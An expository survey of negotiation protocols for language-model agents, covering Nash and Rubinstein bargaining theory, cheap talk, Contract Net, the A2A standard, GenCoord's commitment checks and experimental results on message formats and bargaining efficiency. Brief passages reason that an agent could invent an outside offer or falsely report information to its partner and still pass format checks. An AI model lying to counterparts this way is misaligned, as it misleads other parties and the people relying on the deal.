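# Negotiation and bargaining protocols for language-model agents

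## What a negotiation protocol decides, and the bargaining theory behind it

A negotiation protocol is the set of public rules under which two or more parties try to reach an agreement. It specifies which messages they may send, who moves when, what counts as an agreement and when the talks end. The parties here are LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses messages and actions in pursuit of a goal. These agents often serve different people or hold different information, and must agree on a joint plan (the actions each will take) before any of them acts.

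Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent are arranging a shipment by chatting, without a protocol. The supplier's agent writes that 500 units by Friday looks workable, and the buyer's agent thanks it and books a truck. Neither has named a price, so neither has made an offer that the other could accept as it stood. It is also unclear whether the thanks counted as an acceptance. If the supplier's agent sells the stock to someone else on Thursday, it faces no penalty.

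Real transcripts show confusion over what counts as acceptance. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods in free conversation, then read the transcripts that their software had scored as failures. In one, the agents had settled on 60 units of one good and 40 of the other, but without the word ACCEPT that the software searched for. In another, an agent attached ACCEPT to its own counteroffer, and so accepted terms that the other side had not yet answered. Current technical standards do not solve this problem. Google's Agent2Agent standard, which lets agents from different makers find each other and hand over tasks, governs how messages travel but, as Albayaydh and Zhao point out, has no rules about the quality of the resulting deal.

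### Rules and strategies

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules that applies to every party. *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, 2025) summarizes it as "who can do what when". A strategy is how one agent chooses its moves within those rules, including how stubborn to be and what to give up first.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated talks among several LLM agents, gives a compact example of a full protocol. The agents negotiate five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. In each round, one party proposes a complete deal, with one option per issue. The first deal that passes ends the talks. A failed proposal settles none of the issues, and the talks stop after a set number of rounds. Agents choose what to propose and how to argue for it, but they may not disclose their numerical scores in public messages.

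In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) also identify the negotiation object, which is the set of issues the parties have to settle. A protocol may fix the issues and their values, so that the other side can only accept or reject the offer. It may instead let the parties change the values, or even add issues, as when a car salesman includes a year's free insurance to close a sale.

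The split matters to a designer because, when agents belong to different owners, the protocol is the only part the designer controls. Under some protocols, agents need little strategy. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it. Haggling has no such simple best strategy. Mohammad counts hundreds of published strategies for the standard haggling protocol, with no guarantees on their performance, and argues that researchers should put more of the intelligence into the rules. This is more a research agenda than a result, and Mohammad thinks it highly unlikely that any one protocol could do best in all settings.

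Negotiation also differs from debate, another common way of having several LLM agents talk. In a debate, agents argue opposing positions to improve one shared answer. There is a correct answer, and better arguments should move all the agents towards it. Two agents negotiating how to divide a budget, however, can agree on every fact and still want different deals.

Bargaining is harder when each side has private information. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), one agent plays a hiring manager and another plays a job candidate, and they bargain over issues such as salary, signing bonus, vacation and start date. Each sees only its own payoffs. Their interests clash on some issues, while on others they want the same thing without knowing it. Some pairs of issues also allow a trade in which each agent gives way on the issue it cares about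 less. The agents have to talk to find these trades, but an agent that reveals too much may weaken its position on the issues where their interests clash.

### Judging a deal

A small example makes the standard vocabulary concrete. Albayaydh and Zhao built it for their comparison of structured and free negotiation. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1 per unit; agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. If agent 1 receives *a* units of A and *b* units of B, and agent 2 receives the rest, then

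- agent 1's value is 2*a* + *b*
- agent 2's value is (100 − *a*) + 2(100 − *b*) = 300 − *a* − 2*b*
- the total is 300 + *a* − *b*

The *feasible deals* are those that the parties could carry out together, here every *a* and *b* between 0 and 100. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement; let it be zero for both. A party's *threshold* is the value of its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), and it should refuse any deal worth less than that. If it has no outside alternative, its threshold is its disagreement payoff. Experimenters often arrange this. For example, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, sets outside options to zero to exclude threats to walk away.

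A deal is *individually rational* if it leaves each party at least as well off as no deal would. A party's threshold can rule out many deals. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, one sample party can score at most 100 and has a threshold of 62. On its most important issue, the best option is worth 44 points, and two others are worth 3 and 0. If the group picks either of those two, the party can score at most 59, so it should refuse any deal that includes them.

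In the two-good example, the obvious proposal is an even split, which gives each agent 50 units of each good, worth 150 points, for a total of 300. By the formula for the total, each unit of A moved to agent 1 adds one point, as does each unit of B moved to agent 2. Giving agent 1 all of A and agent 2 all of B therefore yields 200 points each, or 400 in total. This is an *integrative trade*, in which each party gives up what it values less for what it values more.

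The *efficiency ratio* is the parties' total value under the deal they reach, divided by the highest total possible. The even split scores 300/400, or 0.75. A deal is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The even split is not Pareto-efficient, because the trade is better for both agents. If agent 1 takes everything, it gets 300 and agent 2 gets nothing. The efficiency ratio is again 0.75, but this deal is Pareto-efficient because agent 2 can gain only if agent 1 gives something up. Neither measure alone can identify a deal that both sides would consider reasonable.

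### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known way of picking one comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. John Nash, a mathematician, asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to cooperate, and answered: the feasible deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. With *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the parties' utilities and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their disagreement payoffs, they should choose the deal with the largest value of

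(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

among those that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff.

| Deal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Efficiency ratio | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 takes everything | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Even split | 150 | 150 | 300 | 0.75 | 22,500 |
| Agent 1 gets 75 of A and 25 of B | 175 | 175 | 350 | 0.875 | 30,625 |
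| Full trade | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1 | 40,000 |

Nash derived the product from three conditions. The parties never settle on a deal if another is better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. And if they would choose a deal from some set, they still choose it when some of the other deals are removed.

The proof starts by multiplying each party's utilities by a constant so that the deal with the largest product sits at the point (1, 1). The parties may toss a coin to choose between deals, so the feasible points form a convex set, one that contains the whole line between any two of its points. No point in it can have gains that add up to more than 2; otherwise the line from that point to (1, 1) would contain a point whose product exceeds 1. The set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the two parties and has one side along the line where gains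 sum to 2. For that square, the first two conditions leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice. Because the original set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), the third condition makes (1, 1) the choice for the original set as well.

The third condition is the most debatable, because one could reasonably think that the best outcome a party could have hoped for should matter even if the party doesn't get it. Later theorists dropped this condition and arrived at other solutions. Mohammad scores a protocol's fairness by how close its outcomes are to the nearest of several bargaining solutions. In the two-good example, the main solutions all give the full trade.

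They need not agree with the highest total, however. If agent 2 has an outside offer worth 180, the disagreement point becomes (0, 180). Agent 2 would then reject the even split, which gives it only 150. The full trade still beats the outside offer, but agent 2 gains only 20 from it, for a product of 200 × 20 = 4,000. If agent 1 takes 60 units of A and agent 2 takes everything else, the values are 120 and 240, the gains are 120 and 60, and the product is 7,200, the highest available. A good alternative improves a party's terms even if the party never uses it, but here it also lowers the total to 360 and the efficiency ratio to 0.9.

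Nash assumed that bargainers fully know each other's preferences and are equally skilled. LLM agents in experiments usually see only their own payoffs, so only the experimenter can compute Nash's solution and use it as a benchmark. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself, an approach later used in the theory of alternating offers.

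### Why adding up values is risky

The efficiency ratio adds one party's value to another's, which assumes that one point for agent 1 is worth as much as one point for agent 2. The Nash product doesn't need this assumption. A utility function in Nash's sense represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Multiplying all its numbers by ten leaves those preferences unchanged, so the numbers give no basis for equating one agent's points with the other's.

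An example from Nash shows the trouble with maximizing the sum of gains. Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. In the Nash solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4, which raises the sum to 18 but lowers the product to 56. If Jack's numbers are all multiplied by ten, every product grows tenfold, so the Nash solution, which has the highest product, stays the same. But the deal with the highest sum now gives Jack everything except perhaps the pen, which both now value equally, and leaves Bill worse off than if he had made no deal.

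Money removes much of the difficulty of comparing utilities when each party's utility rises roughly in proportion to the amount. Nash showed that the solution is then to choose the barter with the largest total profit and use a payment to equalise the parties' profits. Experimenters make values comparable more crudely, by writing the payoff tables themselves. Both agents' payoffs are then in the same points, so an efficiency ratio is meaningful. Two agents that serve real users have no common scale unless somebody supplies one.

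### Cheap talk and binding agreements

All these numbers depend on both agents keeping their agreement. If each agent instead starts with half of each good, they could agree that agent 1 will send its 50 units of B in exchange for agent 2's 50 units of A. If both deliver, each ends up with a value of 200. If neither does, each stays at 150. If only one delivers, it ends up with 100 and the other with 250. So whatever the other agent does, an agent ends up with 50 more by keeping its own goods.

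A promise to deliver does not change those payoffs. It is *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987) defines in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. A *binding agreement* uses some means of enforcement to restrict what the parties can do later or change what they get for doing it. In the swap, a penalty of more than 50 for failing to deliver would make delivering the better choice whatever the other agent did. Game theorists use the same distinction to separate cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements before play, from noncooperative games, in which nothing enforces the terms.

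Cheap talk can still be useful. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two assumptions that economists sometimes make: that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes, and that nobody should ever believe it. Farrell analyzed a case in which two firms each want to enter a market with room for only one. Talking helps them settle which firm enters, but even a small conflict of interest keeps the coordination incomplete. Talk has similar benefits and limits for the two agents dividing A and B. Agent 1 has good reason to reveal truthfully that it prefers A, because the trade depends on it, but Agent 2 has just as good a reason to invent an outside offer worth 180. A protocol that relies on unverified claims about thresholds therefore gives agents a reason to lie about them.

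### From Contract Net to language models

Computer scientists were writing negotiation protocols long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of processors can share out work without a central controller. A node with a task acts as manager and broadcasts a task announcement. Idle nodes that qualify reply with bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder or bidders it finds most suitable. A contractor may split its task and announce the parts in the same way.

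In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, a processor without sensors acts as manager and announces that it needs signal data from its area. The announcement has four slots: what the task is, who may bid, what a bid must contain, and when bidding closes. A sensor node replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and the award names the two it is to use. The manager judges bids by how well they would cover its area, and the sensor node judges announcements by how close the manager is.

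Bids in this system are binding. This rule is easy to impose because all the nodes work on the same overall problem and none gains by breaking a commitment. The nodes must also already share a vocabulary. Smith left it to the system's user to fill the slots for each new kind of task, and called this difficult.

By the time Jennings and colleagues surveyed automated negotiation in 2001, the agents could also be self-interested. Their survey describes negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, in which each party has a region it would accept. An agent must at least be able to make a proposal and answer one. If it can answer only yes or no, the other side has to keep guessing what was wrong, so Jennings and colleagues recommend critiques ("the price is fine, the delivery date is too late") and counter-proposals. Competitions between negotiating programs have run every year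 since 2010. Programs in this tradition normally need the issues and their possible values in advance.

Language models loosen that requirement. An LLM agent can read a clause that no programmer foresaw, suggest a delivery condition that was not on any list, and explain the suggestion. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, note that natural language brings back the ambiguity that the older formal languages were meant to avoid. Many experimenters now combine free text with structured offers. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, every turn consists of a free message and a structured proposal for the whole contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also lets its agents write freely but puts the offer itself in fields that a machine can check.

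## Writing a proposal that both agents can carry out

Agents can only agree on what somebody has proposed, so a designer first has to decide what a proposal must contain. When two agents divide goods, the proposal must cover every issue and specify who gets which share. A proposal for a joint plan must also list each agent's actions, their order, and anything that must happen before a given step. In both cases, the other agent must be able to tell that the message is an offer, how long the offer stands, and exactly which terms it would be accepting.

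### Why free text leaves room for doubt

Suppose the buyer's agent in the earlier shipment example writes, "Our last supplier charged $9 a unit. If you could ship 600, I could probably justify $8." The $9 is a reference point and the $8 applies to a hypothetical larger order, so neither price is an offer. If the supplier's agent answers that $8 works, the two may have a deal for 600 units, a deal for the 500 they discussed before, or no deal.

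Software that reads transcripts makes similar mistakes. Albayaydh and Zhao ran sealed-bid auctions among LLM agents, and their program at first took the first number in each reply as the bid. Some replies opened with numbered reasoning, so the program recorded a step number instead. After they fixed the program and reran the auction, the winning bid from the affected model matched the bidder's true valuation in all 30 trials. In a subtler case from their bargaining transcripts, the agent that accepted its own counteroffer had also written of a "62/38 split", which doesn't specify which agent gets the 62, or of which good.

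Better software and more careful models would prevent many of these errors. But sometimes a message doesn't make clear whether the sender is committing to a number, and the recipient can't find out by reading it more carefully.

### Four ways to write an offer

Free text is still useful because agents need no shared format and can raise new issues or look for integrative trades before proposing any terms.

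A designer can keep these advantages by letting agents talk freely and attach a formal offer when they want to make one. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement for some pairs of agents working together in the video game Minecraft. The agents could discuss conditions and alternatives in prose, but only the text inside explicit markers counted as the plan they were submitting. A rule about which part counts is necessary because the prose and the formal offer can contradict each other.

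Messages can also consist entirely of JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Each message is typed, meaning it declares whether it is an offer, an acceptance or something else. An ordinary program can read the message, reject it if a field is missing, and calculate what an offer is worth. People can read it too, since the field names are words. But someone has to list the issues to be negotiated beforehand, and the field names make the messages long.

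The most concise option is a plan language, in which an offer is a short string of commands. Once the agents agree, software can turn the commands into actions without interpreting prose. However, both agents must share a vocabulary of actions and can't propose anything outside it. The language in GenCoord has eight actions, such as obtaining, delivering and crafting an item, so an agent could use it to offer to move planks but not to offer a warranty.

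### A schema for the two-good deal

Three types of message are enough to negotiate how to divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The examples below simplify a schema by Albayaydh and Zhao.

```json
{"type": "offer", "task_id": "AB-1", "turn": 3, "deadline_turn": 8,
 "agent_1": {"A": 100, "B": 0},
 "agent_2": {"A": 0, "B": 100}}

{"type": "accept", "task_id": "AB-1", "turn": 4,
 "accepted_offer_ref": 3}

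{"type": "reject_and_exit", "task_id": "AB-1", "turn": 4,
 "reason_code": "no_acceptable_offer"}
```

The first message is agent 1's offer of the full trade, and the other two are alternative replies from agent 2. Agent 2 could instead send a counteroffer as turn 4. Turn numbers increase by one with each message, so software can detect a missing or repeated message. Each turn has only one message, so the number also identifies the offer. The deadline is fixed from the start, and an acceptance after turn 8 has no effect.

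The acceptance contains only the number of the offer it accepts, so an agent can't accept and change the terms in the same message. If the software checks that the other side sent that offer, an agent also can't accept its own proposal. The rules should also settle whether older offers stay open. The simplest choice is that each new offer cancels the ones before it.

Albayaydh and Zhao's original offer lists only the sender's share of each good. Listing both shares takes more space, but it makes clear whose share each number is, and software can check that the units of each good add up to 100. A more serious problem is their rule that the shares the two agents claim in their latest offers must add up to no more than the whole of each good. Taken literally, this forbids haggling, because if agent 1 has asked for 80% of A, agent 2 cannot reply by asking for more than 20%. Checking each offer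 separately avoids this problem.

### What Agent2Agent supplies and leaves open

Even with a shared schema, an agent needs a way to send its proposal to the other agent. The Agent2Agent standard (A2A) provides one. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes a client, which requests work, from a remote agent, which does it. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, usually at a fixed web address, that lists its skills, the connections it supports and how a client must prove its identity. The client reads the card and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has its own ID so that the client can follow its progress.

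A message can contain text, files or structured data, so the JSON offer above would fit inside one. The standard has three technical versions of the connection, which must be functionally equivalent according to the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, *A2A v1.0*. Ghumare points out in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that a client doesn't see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This suits bargaining, where each side has reason to keep its threshold private.

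The A2A standard has no message type for an offer or an acceptance. The project's announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), mentions agents that "negotiate modalities", but this means agreeing on formats such as text or files, not the terms of a deal. A task can be in one of eight states, which track the progress of the work. When the remote agent turns down an offer, INPUT_REQUIRED is a better fit than REJECTED because it pauses the task until the client replies. REJECTED is a final state in which the task accepts no further messages, so using it would end the negotiation after one refused offer.

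The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes other gaps, which engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found when they moved parts of their assistant behind A2A. The standard carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough information about where an answer came from for someone else to check it. A negotiating agent would need this information to check, before relying on an offer, whom the other agent represents and what any factual claims are based on.

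A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate. According to the project's announcement, more than 150 organizations back the standard, and the main cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it. Dougherty (2026) writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that many development frameworks support A2A but its usage remains low. APIs.io, a directory of web services, reports in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* that it found 421 providers that publish an Agent Card, but only 258 of them conformed to version 1.0.

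### LLM-X as a negotiation layer

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes a message system with built-in negotiation steps for personal agents that each represent one user. Negotiations follow the Contract Net pattern, with explicit messages for accepting and rejecting offers. Every message has a JSON envelope that lists an ID, the time, the sender, the recipients, the scope of the user's consent and an expiry time. The offer goes inside the envelope, and a separate schema defines its format. Gateways check the sender's identity and the message's format before delivering it.

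LLM-X separates acknowledging a message from accepting an offer. An acknowledgement only confirms that the message arrived, and if none comes back, the system sends the message again. When the buyer's agent in the shipment example thanked the supplier's agent, the thanks could have meant either. Resending can produce duplicates, which is another reason for an acceptance to refer to an exact message ID.

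Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the message system with Python scripts as the agents, so no language models bargained. The two-minute runs under the strictest acceptance policy ended with no recorded acceptances or rejections. In a 12-hour run with 12 agents, the system handled 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds, which is encouraging for message delivery. In GenCoord, even a very small language model typically needed more than a second to write one message, so agents would spend far more time writing messages than waiting for delivery.

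### How GenCoord turns a proposal into a commitment

Zhu and colleagues put both agents' work into a single proposal. In one of their tasks, two Minecraft agents must fill an order for a crafting table. Agent A sees the order, and agent B sees which of them has to do the crafting. A should hand over wooden planks if B has to craft the table, or the finished table if A has to craft it, but A can't tell which one is needed without hearing from B. When two equally likely tasks look the same to an agent but no course of action is correct for both, the agent can expect to succeed at most half the time without a message from its partner.

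The sender's proposal has two lines. SELF lists what the sender will do, and REQ lists how it wants its partner to continue. In Short DSL, the compact language that Zhu and colleagues designed, A could propose that B do the crafting like this:

```
SELF resource.obtain(item=oak_planks,q=4) > resource.deliver(item=oak_planks,q=4,to=agent_b)
REQ agent_b craft.item(item=crafting_table,q=1,input=oak_planks) > resource.deliver(item=crafting_table,q=1,dst=order_chest)
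```

The sign > means "then", and q is the quantity. A program first checks that the actions exist and that each includes the required information. Next, B's side writes out B's part of the plan, and the program compares the two parts. B's steps must match the requested ones, and both parts must agree on who hands over which item, how many and where. The steps must also have a workable order. If A waited for the table before delivering the planks, and B waited for the planks before making the table, neither could begin. A commitment exists only after the plan passes all these checks.

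B may know something that makes the request wrong, so one version of the protocol has B accept the request, reject it or make a counteroffer. B chooses its reply by a fixed rule that compares the request with B's private information. A rejection ends the exchange without a commitment. A counteroffer names one permitted alternative, such as having A craft the table, and A's language model then rewrites both lines to match.

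This works smoothly because both agents are trying to fill the order and the rule that generates B's answers always reports B's information truthfully. If B were trying to save itself effort, it could falsely claim that A had to do the crafting, and the resulting plan would still pass the compatibility check. The agents also have no terms to negotiate, as they would if one were paying the other for the table.

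A commitment in GenCoord consists of two conditional obligations. The notation C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome) means that the debtor owes the creditor the outcome once the condition holds. For the plan above, the obligations are:

- C(A, B, always, B has received the planks)
- C(B, A, B has received the planks, the table is in the order chest)

A owes the delivery from the start, but B owes nothing until the planks arrive. If they never arrive, only A has failed to meet its obligation. The program checks B's inventory to verify the delivery. It also records the delivery as an event, because the planks disappear from the inventory when B turns them into a table.

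### Fulfilling the wrong commitment

Two agents can do everything they agreed to and still fail the original task if they agreed on the wrong thing. GenCoord therefore scores fulfilment separately from task success. A commitment is fulfilled if the handover and the promised result both happen. The task succeeds only if the result is also what the task required and the right agent did the work.

Zhu and colleagues showed the difference by tampering with B's reply. With the correct reply, the requester, here the hosted model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed the task in 419 of 480 trials. In another 480 trials, they replaced the reply with one that assigned the crafting to the wrong agent. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, delivering the crafting table to the right place each time, but none of the 480 trials counted as a success.

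Honest mistakes had the same effect. In a further 10,240 trials, Zhu and colleagues had the sender's software work out the assignment from a description in ordinary language, using several methods, including small language models and simple text matching. The agents formed 9,732 commitments and fulfilled all but 17, but 2,181 of the fulfilled commitments were for the wrong assignment. Checks on a proposal's format and consistency catch plans that can't work, but do much less to catch a workable plan that nobody wanted. An agent that misunderstands its user's preferences could likewise buy something the user didn't want.

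### What messages cost in tokens and time

To compare message formats, Zhu and colleagues used eight kinds of Minecraft task. Each had two possible assignments that differed in, for example, where the materials should go or what the receiver should make from them. Only the sender knew which one applied. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card, to coordinate in Short DSL, in JSON or through free-form dialogue followed by a structured summary of the plan. All three versions completed every task in a pool of 128 task groups. Their costs, measured on a separate sample, were very different. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.)

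| Format | Output tokens | Bytes sent to partner | Median time to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short DSL | 79 | 76 | 2.27 s |
| JSON with full field names | 268 | 303 | 7.07 s |
| Free-form dialogue | 266 | 1,061 | 7.13 s |

Short DSL cut the median time to a commitment by 68.2% compared with free-form dialogue. The agents then needed more than 20 seconds to carry out the work regardless of format, so the median time for a whole task fell by only 17.4%.

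The JSON messages had the same fields as the Short DSL messages and took the same two model calls, yet they were almost as slow as free-form dialogue. Dividing tokens by time gives about 35 to 38 tokens per second for all three formats, so nearly all the difference in speed comes from how much the model has to write. Formal structure by itself saves almost no time. The JSON messages spelled out names such as `requested_plan` and `depends_on`, so abbreviating them would presumably help. Speed is a reason to prefer typed JSON to prose only if the messages are also short, though there are other good reasons to prefer it.

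The gains were smaller with DeepSeek, which Zhu and colleagues prompted with worked examples instead of training. The dialogue in this test had formal proposals and acceptances attached, so the test compares free text plus a formal offer with a compact language. Short DSL succeeded in all 768 trials and dialogue in 766. Dialogue used 2.8 times as many output tokens and sent 8.1 times as many bytes. Short DSL reduced the average time to a commitment by 30.4%, from 6.17 to 4.29 seconds. Network and service delays, which shorter messages don't remove, may explain part of the smaller gain. Dialogue also cost about 2.6 times as much per trial, partly because its prompts were longer, but that was still less than a tenth of a cent. The time and money saved wouldn't matter for a single large purchase, but they add up for agents that have to coordinate many times an hour.

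A complete request can also make a model call unnecessary. Because the REQ line already lists B's steps, ordinary code can check them and turn them into actions. This cut the receiver's median processing time from 856 milliseconds to less than one. It works only if the receiver has nothing to decide. An agent with its own interests would first have to work out whether the request was worth accepting.

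The sender can also state only a goal and some constraints, and let the receiver work out the steps. Zhu and colleagues tried this in cases where the sender kept the structure of the task private. Stating a goal took 662 bytes on average and listing the steps took 741, both including the acknowledgement. In 100 cases the receiver found a different set of steps that also achieved the goal. A goal gives the receiver more freedom, which is useful when the receiver knows its own situation better than the sender does. The receiver also has to do the planning, although that took only about 2 milliseconds in these simple tasks.

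A proposal can cover one step or several. Zhu and colleagues compared agents that committed to a multistep plan with agents that stopped partway through to make another decision. On four kinds of task that were absent from training, the multistep agents succeeded in 98.1% of trials and the single-step agents in 91.3%. The multistep agents also made fewer decisions, averaging 1.98 per task instead of 2.91. The whole improvement in success rate came from two of the four kinds of task, since both versions scored 100% on the others. The single-step agents were also trained differently, with extra examples for the additional decision, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of plan length. Nothing in these Minecraft worlds changed unexpectedly while the agents worked. If a delivery failed or a price changed, agents with a longer plan would have more to renegotiate.

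## Exchanging offers and counteroffers between two agents

After one agent sends a complete proposal, the protocol must specify how the other agent may respond. The simplest rule lets the other agent accept the proposal, or reject it and make a counteroffer. Other rules push the agents to make concessions, let one agent send several offers at once, or have a mediator draft the proposals.

### Alternating offers

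The *alternating-offers protocol* is ordinary haggling with fixed turns:

1. Agent 1 proposes a complete deal.
2. Agent 2 accepts, rejects or leaves. Accepting turns the offer into the agreement, and leaving ends the talks without one.
3. After a rejection, agent 2 proposes and agent 1 answers.
4. The agents keep swapping roles until one of them accepts or leaves, or the protocol's time runs out.

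Suppose two rational agents are splitting a prize worth 1. They know each other's preferences, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a share of the prize in the next round is worth 90% of the same share now. If the protocol allows three rounds, we can predict what the agents would do by starting at the last round and working backwards, a method called backward induction.

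- **Round 3:** Agent 1 proposes. Agent 2 gets nothing by refusing, so agent 1 can keep the whole prize.
- **Round 2:** Agent 2 proposes. Agent 1 could wait and take everything, which is worth 0.9 now. Agent 2 has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1.
- **Round 1:** Agent 1 proposes. Agent 2 could wait for its 0.1, which is worth 0.09 now. Agent 1 offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

Agent 2 accepts immediately. A threat to refuse anything below half wouldn't be credible, because the agent could get at most 0.1 in the next round.

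The first proposer does so well here because it also makes the last proposal. With two rounds, agent 2 would propose last, and agent 1 would keep only 0.1. In general, the first proposer's share is 1 minus 0.9 times the first proposer's share in a negotiation with one fewer round.

| Maximum number of rounds | First proposer's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
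| 11 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.526 |

The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the game with no limit in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Without a last round there is nowhere to start working backwards, but every round looks the same to whoever is proposing. Call the proposer's share *x*. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now, where *d* is the discount factor. The proposer therefore offers *dx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives

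*x* = 1/(1 + *d*)

For *d* = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.526 and the responder gets 0.474. If the agents have different discount factors, the first proposer's share is (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂), according to the theorem as restated in *Information Bargaining* (2025). Patience matters far more than going first here, since a first proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 94% of the prize from an opponent with a factor of 0.4, but only 16% if the two factors are swapped.

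### Deadlines, turn order and the cost of delay

These results suggest that a fixed number of rounds can favor one agent. Extending the limit from ten rounds to eleven doubles the first proposer's predicted share, although rational agents would settle in round one either way. A designer who needs a limit can choose the first proposer at random, which gives the agents equal prospects before the talks start, though the outcome may still be lopsided.

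Another option is to replace the fixed last round with a risk of breakdown, so that neither agent knows in advance that it will make the last offer. If the protocol ends the talks with a probability of 10% after each rejection, and both agents get zero without a deal, then waiting a round multiplies an agent's expected payoff by 0.9, just as a discount factor of 0.9 would.

Negotiating programs often need some such pressure, because a round of messages takes seconds and costs almost nothing. When delay carries no penalty, Rubinstein's model no longer predicts a particular split. Mohammad argues that alternating offers then reward time-wasting, since an agent that stalls will probably get more concessions. In some evaluations, more than 75% of the offers were repeats. Agents may also avoid exploratory offers because the other side could accept one and make it final. Mohammad describes an alternative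 protocol that addresses both problems. An agent that begins repeating an offer must keep repeating it, and a deal is agreed only when every agent has proposed and accepted it.

### When each side has something to hide

In Rubinstein's model, agents settle at once because each can work out what the other would accept. Real bargainers usually lack this information, so they delay to learn it or to show that they can wait. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations on eBay, in which sellers' offers fell over time, buyers' offers rose, and more patient buyers paid less. Only about a third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement.

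LLM agents can also bargain poorly when each side's price limit is hidden from the other. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a buyer and a seller could agree on any price from $225,000 to $235,000. In a version where they exchanged only numbers, every LLM buyer opened at $225,000 and showed no sign of adjusting to the other side, while sellers running on two of the models revealed their lowest acceptable price early. People opened closer to the middle and settled at around $230,000. The models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current agents would behave.

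Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran a larger test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Their contract sets a quantity and a total payment. Customer demand averages either 80 or 40 units. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller initially considers them equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent's prompt states both agents' discount factors, which range from 0.4 to 0.9.

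A buyer facing high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since the seller would then expect less profit to share. A buyer facing low demand wants to prove it, and can do so fairly convincingly by ordering a small quantity, because a high-demand buyer would lose sales by doing the same.

In theory, rational agents would agree within two rounds, averaging 1.25 in the conditions that Liang and Xu tested. If the buyer goes first, its opening offer reveals the demand and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept; a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts.

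The experiments covered nine models: a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Each offer consisted of a quantity, a payment and a free-text message. In another 2,160 negotiations, the agents could send only the two numbers and a decision to accept or reject.

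| | Theory | Numbers and messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 100% | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average rounds to agreement | 1.25 | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Efficiency ratio, all models | 100% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Efficiency ratio, flagships | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Efficiency ratio, baseline models | 100% | 91.0% | 87.7% |

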